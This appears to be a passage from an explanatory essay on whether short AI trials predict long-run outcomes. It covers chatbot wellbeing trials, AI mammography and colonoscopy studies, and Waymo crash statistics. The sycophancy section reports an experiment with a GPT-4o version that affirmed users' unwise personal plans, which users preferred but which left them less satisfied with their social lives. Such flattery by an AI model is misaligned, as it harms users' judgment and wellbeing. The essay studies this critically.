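After a month, relationship-seeking had no discernible effect on emotional health (0.00 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05) or on loneliness and social ties. This is good evidence against a large average effect within a month, but a few users could still have been seriously harmed. If one user in a hundred got worse by two standard deviations, the average would fall by only 0.02, well inside the interval.

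The topic of conversation had a small effect. People who discussed personal matters found their first session more engaging than those who discussed politics, but their emotional health was 0.06 standard deviations worse at the end of the month. Compared with people in the single-conversation study, those who discussed politics were better off, and those who discussed personal matters were no worse off. This suggests that the personal conversations failed to help rather than did harm, although participants were not randomly assigned between the two studies.

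### Three weeks of agreement

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) includes an experiment in which 500 people briefly tried three unlabelled versions of GPT-4o: one that affirmed their views, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6 percent chose the sycophantic version, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

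In a longer experiment, 1,364 US adults either had 12 conversations over three weeks with one of these versions or used no chatbot for the study. The researchers chose personal situations in which the user was considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship. By the end, people with the sycophantic version were less satisfied with their real social lives than people with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The difference is a fifth of a standard deviation, conventionally a small effect. People with the sycophantic version were also nearly as inclined to take personal problems to the chatbot as to friends and family, but they did not spend less time with other people.

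The sycophantic version, which most people would pick after a few minutes, left its users slightly less satisfied with their social lives than the neutral version did. A preference test cannot detect this kind of reversal, but the evidence for it is modest. Satisfaction with social life was an exploratory measure, and the two versions did not differ on three of the trial's four main outcomes (feeling understood by other people, intellectual humility and an inflated view of oneself). Because the comparison is with a neutral chatbot, it doesn't show whether these users were worse off than they would have been with no chatbot.

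A short test could have given some warning if it had measured something other than preference. Ibrahim and colleagues had 592 people discuss a problem with one version and then imagine discussing it with someone they knew. After one conversation with the sycophantic version, people expected to need more effort to make that person understand them (by 0.18 standard deviations) and felt less need to talk further. This matches the direction of the three-week result. But researchers would have to establish trial-level surrogacy, by repeating the comparison for many changes to a chatbot, before a developer could use the question at a gate.

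### Taking the tool away

In education, the long-run outcome is often what a student can do without help. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. In maths practice sessions, some students used a GPT-4 chatbot similar to ordinary ChatGPT, others used a tutoring version designed to give hints instead of answers, and the rest had no chatbot. Practice scores were 48 percent higher with the ordinary chatbot and 127 percent higher with the tutor than without a chatbot.

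The students then took an exam without a chatbot. Those who had practised with the ordinary version scored 17 percent lower than those who had practised without one. Students who had used the tutoring version mostly avoided this loss, but they no longer had the large advantage they had shown during practice.

Normally, a student who does well in practice has learned something, so practice scores are a reasonable surrogate for exam results. When students practice with a chatbot, their scores measure the student and the software together. The ordinary chatbot's results are a case of the surrogate paradox. To avoid being misled, researchers only had to test the students once without the tool. Developers could do the same for any software meant to build a skill. A month of practice data would not replace that test, however large the sample.

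### Dropout and the missing years

People who leave a study may differ from those who stay. They might quit because the chatbot upset them, or because they felt better and no longer needed it. The trials paid participants and kept most of them, but the longest study lost most of its participants.

| Study | Length | Participants | Stayed to the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues | One session, follow-up after 2–3 weeks | 2,302 | About 95% |
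| Ibrahim and colleagues | 3 weeks | 1,364 | 84% with a chatbot, 90% without |
| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | 2,028 | 89% |
| *Living with AI Companions* (2026) | About a year | 1,182 | 37% |

The last of these studies surveyed users of the companion service Character.AI twice, about a year apart. It found that sustained companionship with AI predicted lower wellbeing, through less contact with people. The study had no random assignment, so the direction of causation is uncertain, and only 439 people answered the second survey.

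Suppose that 10 percent of those who answered had become seriously worse. If none of the missing people had, the true share would be about 4 percent, and if all of them had, about 67 percent. At the 89 percent completion rate of Kirk and colleagues' trial, the range would be 9 to 20 percent. *Living with AI Companions* uses a standard correction that models who is likely to return and adjusts the results to match. This can help, but it depends on assumptions about the missing people that no one can check from the survey data.

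One drawback of payment is that it keeps people in a trial who would have stopped using the chatbot at home. In the Character.AI study, 108 of the 439 who returned had given up chatbots altogether. Trials that fix the length and number of sessions also leave out the people who would have talked all night. Fixed use gives a clean estimate of a chatbot's effect on a typical volunteer, but the people at greatest risk may use chatbots very differently.

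Researchers also can't simply extend a month's trend. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, users' preference for relationship-seeking chatbots over colder ones shrank by about 0.36 points per session. At that rate, it would vanish about 11 sessions after the twentieth, and users would then prefer the colder versions. But people usually tire of something quickly at first and more slowly later, so the preference might instead level off at 3 points. Sadness at parting rose by 1.92 points a week on a 100-point scale. It couldn't keep rising at that rate, which would add about 100 points in a year.

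The surrogate index could in principle estimate long-run effects from these short trials, as it did for job training in California. But it requires records of users' wellbeing several years later, and chatbots of this kind have not been in wide use long enough for many such records to exist. The earliest ones will also describe models that few people still use.

### Simulated users

Researchers can also test long relationships by replacing the person with a language model. In *Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated children and young adults who talked to a companion chatbot for 30 days. They argue that researchers could not ethically expose real children to conversations meant to bring out harm.

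Each simulated user has a profile and a set of psychological variables, such as separation anxiety, scored from 0 to 1. Every morning, one model turns these scores into an inner monologue, and a second uses it and memories of earlier days to play the user for up to seven exchanges. In the evening, a third model reads the conversation and changes each variable by at most 0.2, so moods shift gradually. This third model also helps choose the next day's events from three drafted scenes.

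GPT-4.1 acts as judge and rates the chatbot's safety each day from 0 to 4. When a day scores 0 or 1, the judge looks for the earlier reply that started the problem and also takes a point off the score for the day of that reply. The test can therefore penalise a reply that seemed harmless when the chatbot gave it. Shen and colleagues ran 432 such relationships, covering six chatbots, four age groups, six kinds of risk at each age, and three levels of psychological vulnerability.

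To find risk that a short test would miss, they compare each relationship with its own first day. If $s_1, s_2, \dots$ are the daily safety scores, a relationship still counts as safe on day *t* when

$$\frac{s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_t}{t} \ge s_1.$$

By day 30, only 37.5 percent of MiniMax-M2.5's relationships met this condition. The figures were 43.1 percent for GPT-5, 45.8 for DeepSeek-V3, 48.6 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 51.4 for Qwen3 and 55.6 for GPT-4o. Most of the decline came in the first 20 days, or 140 exchanges, which Shen and colleagues treat as the minimum length for a stable test. The models ranked differently on average safety, with GPT-5 the best and DeepSeek-V3 the worst.

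The age groups also have two rankings. The second column below shows the 30-day average share of relationships still meeting the condition, so a low figure means a short test would miss more.

| Simulated age | Average safety (0–4) | Share still at first-day level, averaged over 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 3–6 | 2.91 | 55.3% |
| 7–13 | 3.17 | 54.5% |
| 14–18 | 3.17 | 51.3% |
| 19–29 | 2.64 | 56.1% |

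Conversations with young adults were the least safe on average, but short tests missed the most risk in conversations with adolescents. The less safe a group's conversations were on average, the less risk short tests tended to miss, possibly because of how the condition works. A relationship that starts with the top score of 4 fails the condition after a single 3, while one that starts at 0 can never fail it.

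If a chatbot had a 70 percent chance of scoring 4 and a 30 percent chance of scoring 3 every day, all its relationships would meet the condition on the first day. By day 30, nearly all those that started at 4 would have had at least one 3, and only the 30 percent that started at 3 would still pass. The curve would fall steeply and then level off, as it did in the simulation, even though the chatbot had not become less safe. This cannot be the whole explanation, since DeepSeek-V3 had the lowest average safety and still lost more relationships than most chatbots. But comparing average scores in the first and last weeks would give better evidence of decline.

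Three experts rescored 100 episodes, and the judge's scores agreed well with theirs (a weighted kappa of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement). This supports the judge's scoring of conversations, but it doesn't show how closely the simulated users resemble people, because Shen and colleagues did not compare them with real users over time. When a simulated teenager grows dependent, it is because one model raised a number and another generated behavior to match. In the terms used for other surrogates, the simulation has output-level validity but lacks trial-level evidence.

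Researchers could get some of that evidence by simulating a trial that people have already completed. For example, they could have simulated users talk to Kirk and colleagues' five versions of Llama and check whether the warm versions' lead also shrinks from 11 points to 4. Until such checks succeed, simulations are useful mainly for finding behaviour worth testing in a trial. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) take the same position in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* and say that claims about human consequences need human evidence.

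### Stating how long the evidence runs

Li, Jiang and Liu focus mainly on harm that builds up through repeated use without any single event that a reviewer would flag. In their example, someone keeps asking a chatbot whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply may be sympathetic and reasonable, but over many sessions the person finds it harder to consider other explanations. Such harm is easy to overlook because there is no incident to report, other things in the person's life could have caused it, and someone has to decide in advance what to measure and for how long.

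They compare chatbots with social media cautiously. A feed can narrow what a person sees even when each post is acceptable, and the same amount of use can accompany better wellbeing in one adolescent and worse in another. They treat these findings as a guide to what researchers should measure in chatbots, and accept that repeated use may also help people.

They propose that companies state what their safety evidence covers, including which outputs and patterns of use they tested, on whom, in what configuration, and for how long they followed people. A product meant for regular personal advice or companionship should come with evidence about sustained use. Today, the maker of a new companion app might honestly say that it tested this version in single sessions, and that the most similar trials with people lasted three or four weeks and used older models.

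In response to the objection that long studies are expensive and would delay products that help people, Li and colleagues argue that the evidence required should be in proportion to what the company claims and how plausible the harm is. A tool for one isolated task would need far less evidence than a permanent personal adviser. Companies could also test reversible safeguards while better evidence accumulates, and would not have to prove that a product causes no long-term harm before releasing it.

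This answers the objection to the disclosure itself, which takes an afternoon to write. It is less convincing on evidence about sustained use, because Li and colleagues do not say how long is long enough or who decides. Models also change before trials finish. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their experiments between January and April 2026 on a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, and OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT partway through.

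Trials that vary one trait, such as warmth or agreement, partly avoid this problem. Later models may share that trait, so a developer can measure how warm or sycophantic a new model is and look up how a month of that behaviour affected people. This still assumes that the old and new models are comparable, but that is a much weaker assumption than that a good first session predicts a good year. To study periods longer than a month, a company could release a model widely, keep a randomly chosen group of users on a less warm setting for a year, and ask both groups about their sleep, friendships and mood. The company would not have to delay the release, but it would need users' consent to collect such sensitive information.

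## AI in cancer screening: detection rates, later cancers and doctors' skills

Cancer registries record who develops cancer in the years after a screening visit, so researchers can check an AI tool's early results against later ones without keeping volunteers in a study. They have done this for two generations of software that reads mammograms. The first spread through the United States before anyone had tested it on a large scale in ordinary clinics, while the second went through a Swedish trial that took almost five years and measured several outcomes in turn.

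### Computer-aided detection

Computer-aided detection (CAD) marks suspicious spots on a mammogram, and the radiologist decides whether any of them need further tests. The US Food and Drug Administration approved it in 1998, after promising studies on selected sets of images. Few radiologists used it until 2002, when Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, raised its payment for CAD. By 2008, radiologists used it on 74 percent of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. As with the heart drugs in CAST, large studies of the results came only after CAD was widely used.

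NIH's *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (2007) summarises the first large study of computer-aided detection (CAD), by Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, and colleagues. They studied 429,345 mammograms from 222,135 women at 43 centres, seven of which adopted CAD between 1998 and 2002. At those seven, the share of healthy women whom radiologists correctly cleared (the specificity) fell from 90.2 to 87.2 percent, and biopsies rose by about 20 percent. Cancer detection rose only from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000 mammograms. The share of cancers that screening caught (the sensitivity) rose from 80.4 to 84.0 percent, but this could easily be chance, because the CAD readings included only 156 women with cancer. Fenton's team estimated that each additional cancer diagnosed because of CAD came with 156 needless recalls for more tests and 14 needless biopsies.

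The study had weaknesses. Few centres had adopted CAD, their radiologists were new to it, and most of the images were on film. AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* describes another study, of 231,221 mammograms, that found higher sensitivity with only a small rise in recalls. When Fenton's group repeated its analysis on 1.6 million mammograms, specificity fell much less, from 91.9 to 91.4 percent. But sensitivity did not change, NEJM Clinician reports.

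*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) dealt with most of the objections. It compared 495,818 digital mammograms read with CAD to 129,807 read without it. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software did not change the results.

| | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (95% interval) | 85.3% (83.6–86.9) | 87.3% (84.5–89.7) |
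| Specificity (95% interval) | 91.6% (91.0–92.2) | 91.4% (90.6–92.0) |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Invasive cancers detected per 1,000 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| In situ cancers detected per 1,000 | 1.2 | 0.9 |

Radiologists found more in situ cancers with CAD, but not more cancers of any other kind. In situ cancers are still confined to the place where they began, and some never spread. Among the 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without CAD, sensitivity was lower with it (83.3 against 89.6 percent). Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this subgroup result, and because CAD was not assigned at random, radiologists may have used it on harder images. Even so, they found no benefit on any measure from CAD, which cost over 400 million dollars a year. In *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD*, Fenton called on Congress to stop the payments and argued that society should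 not invest broadly in such technology until large studies prove that it works in practice.

### Why the early evidence misled

The early studies used sets of images with far more cancers than a clinic sees. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* (2003) had 19 radiologists read 120 cases, of which 31 were cancers. With CAD, they recognised 42.1 percent of the cancers instead of 32.2 percent, and recalled 23.9 percent of the healthy women instead of 16.9 percent. In this set, CAD added only about two false alarms for each extra cancer found. If the same changes held in a screening programme, where perhaps 5 women in 1,000 have cancer, screening 1,000 women with CAD would find half an extra cancer and add about 70 false alarms, or 140 for each extra cancer. That is close to the 156 that Fenton's team estimated from real clinics.

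The headline figures also measured only the software's performance, by counting the cancers it marked. In a clinic, a mark helps only if the radiologist acts on it. Lehman and colleagues consider the most optimistic assumption, that CAD raises sensitivity by a fifth. A radiologist reading 1,000 mammograms would then have to act on the one mark that shows an otherwise missed cancer while dismissing 2,000 to 4,000 false ones.

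Both the presence and the absence of a computer-aided detection (CAD) mark can sway a radiologist. In *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*, 64 percent of cases had at least one mark, and readers were more likely to recall women with marks whether or not they had cancer. Some of this is expected, because the software may mark shadows that a radiologist would find suspicious anyway. Errors caused by a missing mark are harder to notice. Lehman and colleagues cite an experiment in which radiologists were less likely to report a visible abnormality when CAD had left it unmarked. In many clinical studies, the radiologist recorded a verdict without CAD and then another with it immediately afterward. That design shows what the marks add to a careful unaided reading, but not what happens when a busy radiologist starts to rely on them.

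CAD did better as a replacement for a second reader. An English trial of 31,057 women, *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), found that one reader with CAD detected about as many cancers as two readers without it, but recalled slightly more women. European programmes normally use two readers, so the software could save work there. The American studies mostly tested whether CAD improved on a radiologist already working alone, and results from one use are weak evidence about the other.

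### The MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, MASAI, tested a newer program, Transpara, as a way to reduce the number of readings by radiologists. The software was trained on over 200,000 examinations and gives each new one a risk score from 1 to 10. In the AI group, one radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, about 7 percent of the total. In the standard group, two radiologists read every examination. The software also marked suspicious spots, but only on the highest-scoring 30 percent of examinations, and radiologists were supposed to look at the images before switching the marks on.

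The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites between April 2021 and December 2022. Its results then appeared in three stages.

| Published | Outcome | AI group, per 1,000 | Standard group, per 1,000 | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Cancers found at screening, first 80,000 women | 6.1 | 5.1 | 1.2 (1.0–1.5) |
| 2025 | Cancers found at screening, all women | 6.4 | 5.0 | 1.29 (1.09–1.51) |
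| 2026 | Cancers found between screenings, over two years | 1.55 | 1.76 | 0.88 (0.65–1.18) |

The first stage was a safety check. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues explain that a single reader might miss cancers that a second would have caught. They had therefore decided in advance that they could halt the trial if the AI group's detection rate was as low as 3 per 1,000. The programme normally found about 5 per 1,000, so the AI group could have missed almost two-fifths of the usual cancers without triggering the rule. The threshold was low, but passing it only allowed the trial to enrol its last 26,000 women and keep following everyone. The AI group passed easily, with 44 percent fewer readings. But Lång and colleagues also wrote that clinics short of radiologists could consider adopting the method, although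 they did not yet know how many cancers each group had missed.

The second stage examined the types of extra cancer found with AI. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, counted 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the standard group, with almost the same number of false alarms (772 and 765). Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ. Most of the extra invasive tumours were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. Hernström and colleagues concluded that screening programmes could safely use AI to reduce the workload, and left its effect on prognosis to the next stage.

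### Why finding more cancers may not save lives

Screening helps a woman if it finds a dangerous tumour early enough to change what happens to her. Detection rates can rise in two other ways.

Screening can find a cancer that would never have troubled the woman in her lifetime. This is called overdiagnosis, and it can lead to surgery, and perhaps radiotherapy, that she didn't need. Screening also brings diagnosis forward, by a period called lead time. Suppose a tumour would have caused symptoms at 62 and death at 66. If screening finds it at 60 and earlier treatment works no better, the woman lives six years after her diagnosis instead of four, but she still dies at 66.

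The mix of tumours in MASAI was mostly reassuring about overdiagnosis. Screening with AI support found no additional low-grade in situ cancers, the type most likely to be harmless, and it found 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, compared with 6 in the standard group. But 33 of the 53 additional invasive cancers were grade I, which looks the least aggressive under the microscope. Tumour type also can't show for certain how a cancer would have behaved.

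Tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that builds up an image in layers, finds more breast cancers than standard mammography. But Lång and colleagues note that it has not convincingly reduced the number of cancers that appear later.

### Interval cancers

An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next scheduled screening. Interval cancers tend to be more dangerous than cancers found at screening. The ecancer article *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports that radiologists could have spotted 20 to 30 percent of them on the earlier mammogram. Others grew quickly between screenings.

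Interval cancers have a clear advantage over detection as a surrogate for deaths. A harmless tumour that would never have caused symptoms would not have become an interval cancer, so finding it raises the detection rate without lowering the number of interval cancers. Lead time is still a problem, because catching a tumour a year before it would have caused symptoms means one fewer interval cancer, even if the earlier treatment makes no difference.

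MASAI mainly tested whether AI support would raise the interval cancer rate by more than 20 percent, the largest increase the investigators would accept in return for fewer readings. There were 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the standard group. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the two groups' rates, calculated from these counts, has an upper end of 1.18, just below the limit of 1.2, and two more interval cancers in the AI group would have pushed it above the limit.

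The trial therefore supports the claim that AI can save nearly half of the readings without a large rise in missed cancers, but it does not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. The best single estimate is a 12 percent fall, though the data fit anything from a 35 percent fall to an 18 percent rise. ecancer's headline was that AI led to fewer aggressive cancers. There were 43 interval cancers of aggressive types with AI against 59 without it, but this difference is also uncertain, as the data fit a ratio anywhere from about 0.49 to 1.08. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, notes that the 12 percent fall was not significant and still says that the result confirms AI's role in future screening. This is fair if the role is to save radiologists' time. The trial's investigators said that the findings could justify using AI in screening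 programmes, with continuous monitoring.

Screening with AI support found 76 more cancers than standard screening, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards, which left totals of 420 in the AI group and 355 in the standard group. Random assignment should have given the groups nearly equal numbers of tumours to begin with, and chance alone would not easily produce a gap of 65. Many of the extra cancers must be tumours that would otherwise have surfaced after the two years, for instance at the next screening, or not at all. The next round should help to tell which, because fewer cancers should turn up in the AI group if AI found dangerous tumours early, but not if it found harmless ones.

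Until then, the trial's sensitivity figures need careful interpretation. Screening caught 81 percent of the AI group's cancers and 74 percent of the standard group's. But adding 65 harmless tumours to the standard group's results would raise its sensitivity from 74 to 78 percent without preventing any interval cancers.

### From interval cancers to deaths

Nobody yet knows whether AI-supported screening changes the number of women who die of breast cancer, and MASAI is too small to show this. If one woman in 1,000 would die of a cancer that this round of screening could have caught, and AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, a trial would need about 1.5 million women in each group and many years of follow-up to detect the difference reliably.

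This is a good reason to use a surrogate, but the case for using interval cancers as one still rests largely on the poor prognosis of patients who have them, rather than on evidence across trials that effects on interval cancers predict effects on long-run outcomes.

### A chain of outcomes

Other staged releases can follow MASAI's design. Researchers rank outcomes by how closely they reflect the decision's purpose, then check each one, starting with the least direct, before relying more heavily on the tool. Good results on stored images justify a trial, and a detection rate above the safety floor justifies continuing it. Information about tumour types might justify limited use with monitoring, and the interval cancer rate might justify wide use. A claim about lives saved requires evidence about deaths. CAD went from tests on stored images to national payment without the intermediate checks,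 which it later failed. Regulators who grant conditional approval reason similarly to MASAI's researchers.

Researchers have to fix the order and the limits beforehand, or they can stop at whichever outcome looks best. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes another Swedish trial that did this. It uses AI to choose women with clear mammograms for an additional MRI scan. Its protocol specified that cancers found by MRI would come first, as a secondary outcome, and that the main outcome would be advanced cancer within 27 months.

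Measuring interval cancers takes time. By the time MASAI reported them in January 2026, several programmes in Sweden and Denmark had already adopted AI, largely because of staff shortages, according to ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half*. The software MASAI used, Transpara 1.7, had also been updated. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared that version with the newer 2.1 on the same past mammograms. The new version gave the top score to 93.5 percent of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1 percent. For interval cancers, the figures were 44.5 and 45.0 percent. A programme that judged the update only by cancers found at screening would expect an improvement that the interval cancer results don't support.

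Lång and colleagues planned for software updates by storing the trial's mammograms. Researchers can run each new version on them and compare its scores with what later happened to the women, which takes days instead of years. But this tests only the software, as the early CAD studies did, and cannot show how radiologists will respond to the new scores.

### What routine use does to doctors

An AI screening tool can affect the doctors who use it as well as their patients. The best-known evidence of this comes from colonoscopy, where software analyses the video from inside the bowel and highlights possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, lists colonoscopy and breast screening as the areas where randomised trials give the strongest evidence of benefit.

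Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how experienced doctors performed without AI after getting used to it. Four Polish centres introduced AI at the end of 2021 and then used it on some days and not others. The researchers compared 795 unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the change with 648 from the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

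The doctors may have come to rely on the software's prompts and searched less carefully without them. But the study compared two periods without random assignment, and other things may have changed between them. The 648 unaided examinations were only part of the later workload, so the doctors were probably busier. The patients may also have differed in ways that adjusting for age and sex did not capture. Only 19 doctors took part, and since each examined many patients, the interval may be too narrow. Three months is too short to distinguish a lasting loss of skill from a temporary lapse of attention. The study gives researchers reason to look for the effect elsewhere, but it is weak evidence of how large the effect is.

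An ordinary trial comparing aided with unaided work would miss such a loss of skill, because the loss lowers the control group's results and makes the software look more useful. Suppose these doctors found adenomas in 26 percent of patients with the software on. A trial run after the software was introduced would compare that with their unaided rate of 22.4 percent and show a gain of 3.6 points, even though they had found adenomas in a larger share of patients before they had the software.

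MASAI has this limitation because the same 16 radiologists read for both groups, rolling a die before each session to decide which. Subtracting the first published counts from the final ones gives rough detection rates for the last 26,000 women of about 7.2 per 1,000 with AI and 4.6 without, compared with 6.1 and 5.1 earlier. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists had learned to use the AI and trusted it more. A decline in unaided skill would also widen the gap between the groups. The fall from 5.1 to 4.6 could well be due to chance, since the later rate is based on 59 cancers, and over the whole trial the standard group's rate matched the programme's usual 5 per 1,000. The trial shows no clear decline in unaided skill, but it was not designed to detect one.

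Doctors' unaided skill matters even where the software is always on. In MASAI, the software failed to score 368 examinations, which doctors had to read without it. Radiologists recalled only 39 percent of the women it placed at extra-high risk, and this judgement kept false alarms down. To measure a loss of skill, a programme could randomly assign centres or doctors, instead of patients, to start using AI at different times, and have all the doctors read a set of cases without it at regular intervals. The first test has to take place before the software is introduced, because the baseline can't be measured afterwards.

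## Robotaxis: from minor crashes to deaths

Companies that run driverless taxis also get evidence about minor mishaps before deaths, because mishaps are common and deaths are rare. They first count how often a safety driver takes over, then crashes with nobody at the wheel, then injuries, then serious injuries. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, has published figures for these measures since 2020, so anyone can compare its early results with its later ones. Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, won wider permits alongside Waymo in August 2023 but lost its permission to operate without a safety driver that October.

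| Stage | Miles | What Waymo counted | Waymo's total | Expected from human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety driver at the wheel, 2019 | 6.1 million | Contacts, real and simulated | 46 | No fair comparison |
| First driverless miles | 1 million | Injury crashes | 0 | About 3 |
| Driverless, to October 2023 | 7.1 million | Injury crashes | 4 | About 20 |
| Driverless, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | Crashes with a serious injury or death | About 3 | About 58 |

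*Safety performance of the Waymo rider-only automated driving system*, by Victor, Kusano and colleagues, describes a first million miles with no injuries. That was too few miles to show that the system was safer than human drivers. By the rule of three, its injury rate could still have been as high as 3 per million miles, slightly above the human rate of about 2.8.

### Miles with a safety driver

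In 2019 Waymo's cars drove 6.1 million miles around Phoenix with trained operators who could take over at any moment. The number of takeovers is a poor measure of safety, because operators are cautious. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) reports simulations of what would have happened without each takeover, to identify those that prevented a collision. In each simulation, the driving software started with the car's position, speed and sensor readings and kept driving for a few seconds. If the car's path crossed another road user's, a model of human reactions predicted whether that person would have braked or swerved in time. In more than 99.9 percent of the simulations, the car touched nothing.

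The remaining takeovers gave 29 simulated contacts, alongside 18 real ones. On this estimate, the operators prevented 62 percent of all contacts. (One real collision happened during 65,000 miles with no operator, and without it the share is 63 percent.)

The operators affected which kinds of crash happened as well as how many. Of 15 angled collisions, such as one car turning across another's path, 14 occurred only in simulation. Of 16 rear-end collisions, 14 were real, because an operator can do little to prevent another driver from running into the back of a stopped car. The real contacts were therefore mostly rear-end collisions, which make up only 5 percent of fatal collisions in the United States, compared with 24 percent for angled collisions.

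Supervised testing predicted the later driverless record much better once Waymo added the simulated contacts. Real contacts alone came to 2.8 per million miles, and real and simulated contacts together came to 7.5. Waymo's driverless cars in Phoenix later had 7.1 reported crashes per million miles. Some of that agreement is luck, because the software, the service area and the definition of a crash had all changed. In San Francisco the driverless rate was 19.4 per million miles, so even the corrected Phoenix figure would have been far too low there.

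### Building a human benchmark

A driverless crash rate is hard to interpret without a human rate for the same streets. Waymo calculates one from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates, using only passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. It counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. The average police-recorded crash involves 1.8 vehicles, while Waymo's figures include only its own cars, so counting human crashes would nearly halve the human rate and make Waymo look worse than it is. Waymo then gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since busy districts have more crashes per mile.

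The last step corrects for crashes that nobody reports. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, estimates that 32 percent of injury crashes never reach the police. In the first large comparison, at 7.1 million miles, this raised the human injury rate from 1.91 to

$$\frac{1.91}{1-0.32} \approx 2.8 \text{ per million miles.}$$

Waymo's rate was 0.56, 80 percent below the corrected figure and 71 percent below the uncorrected one. The correction makes Waymo's advantage look larger, but the advantage exists without it.

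Minor contacts are the first outcome a company can count in large numbers, but they are the hardest to compare with human driving, and the result depends on the benchmark. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) used two human crash rates for San Francisco. Police records, scaled up for unreported crashes, gave 10.5 per million miles. Recording equipment in ride-hailing cars, which also picked up kerb strikes, gave 64.9. Waymo's rate was 57 percent higher than the first and 70 percent lower than the second. An earlier study had compared all of Waymo's reported contacts, however slight, with police-reported human crashes, and wrongly concluded that Waymo crashed four times as often.

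### Whether the early estimates held

Readers can compare Waymo's cumulative estimates. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025) covers the third estimate.

| Driverless miles | Data up to | Fewer injury crashes | Fewer crashes with a serious injury or death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.1 million | October 2023 | 80% | Too few miles |
| 56.7 million | January 2025 | About 80% | 85% |
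| 127 million | September 2025 | About 80% | About 90% |
| 170.7 million | December 2025 | 82% | 92% |
| 271.3 million | June 2026 | 82% | 95% |

The first estimate of the reduction in injury crashes was almost the same as the last. The two are nearly independent, since the first 7.1 million miles make up less than 3 percent of the final total. The close match was partly luck, because the first estimate was based on four crashes and its 95 percent confidence interval ran from 44 to 96 percent. Waymo (2023) had also announced a reduction of 85 percent, which the published paper lowered to 80. But even a 44 percent reduction would have been a large improvement on human drivers, and the later data confirmed a large improvement.

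The serious-injury estimates overlap much more, so the added miles are more informative than the totals. Waymo's percentages imply about 3 such crashes by December 2025, when human drivers would have had about 38. By June 2026, after Waymo had driven another 100 million miles, the human figure had risen to about 58 and Waymo's was still about 3. Waymo's latest figure may rise, because the company lists a crash as unknown until it obtains the police report.

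Waymo's injury rate rose from 0.56 to 0.67 per million miles, but the reduction held at about 80 percent because the benchmark also rose, from 2.8 to 3.8. Both rates rose as the mix of cities changed and Waymo began adjusting for busier districts. The reduction varies by city, from 65 percent in Los Angeles to 90 percent in San Francisco.

A good average therefore doesn't guarantee the same result in a new city or with new software. Waymo pools all its software versions because splitting the miles would leave too few crashes in each group. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) treats each release as a possible change in risk. Its insurance-pricing model gives a city's own record only 12 to 46 percent of the weight and the wider pattern the rest. In its first results for Atlanta, Waymo (2026) highlighted that it had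 no serious-injury crashes, compared with an expected 1.2 for human drivers. But human drivers would also have had none about 30 percent of the time. The 86 percent fall in injury crashes there was much stronger evidence.

### A check by the insurers' institute

Waymo's own researchers produced most of these estimates. In *Rise of the machines*, published in July 2026 by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US car insurers fund, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) handled unreported crashes differently. They read the companies' crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They classed 22 percent as definitely or possibly reportable. This filters the driverless data to match police records, instead of scaling up the human data to include unreported crashes.

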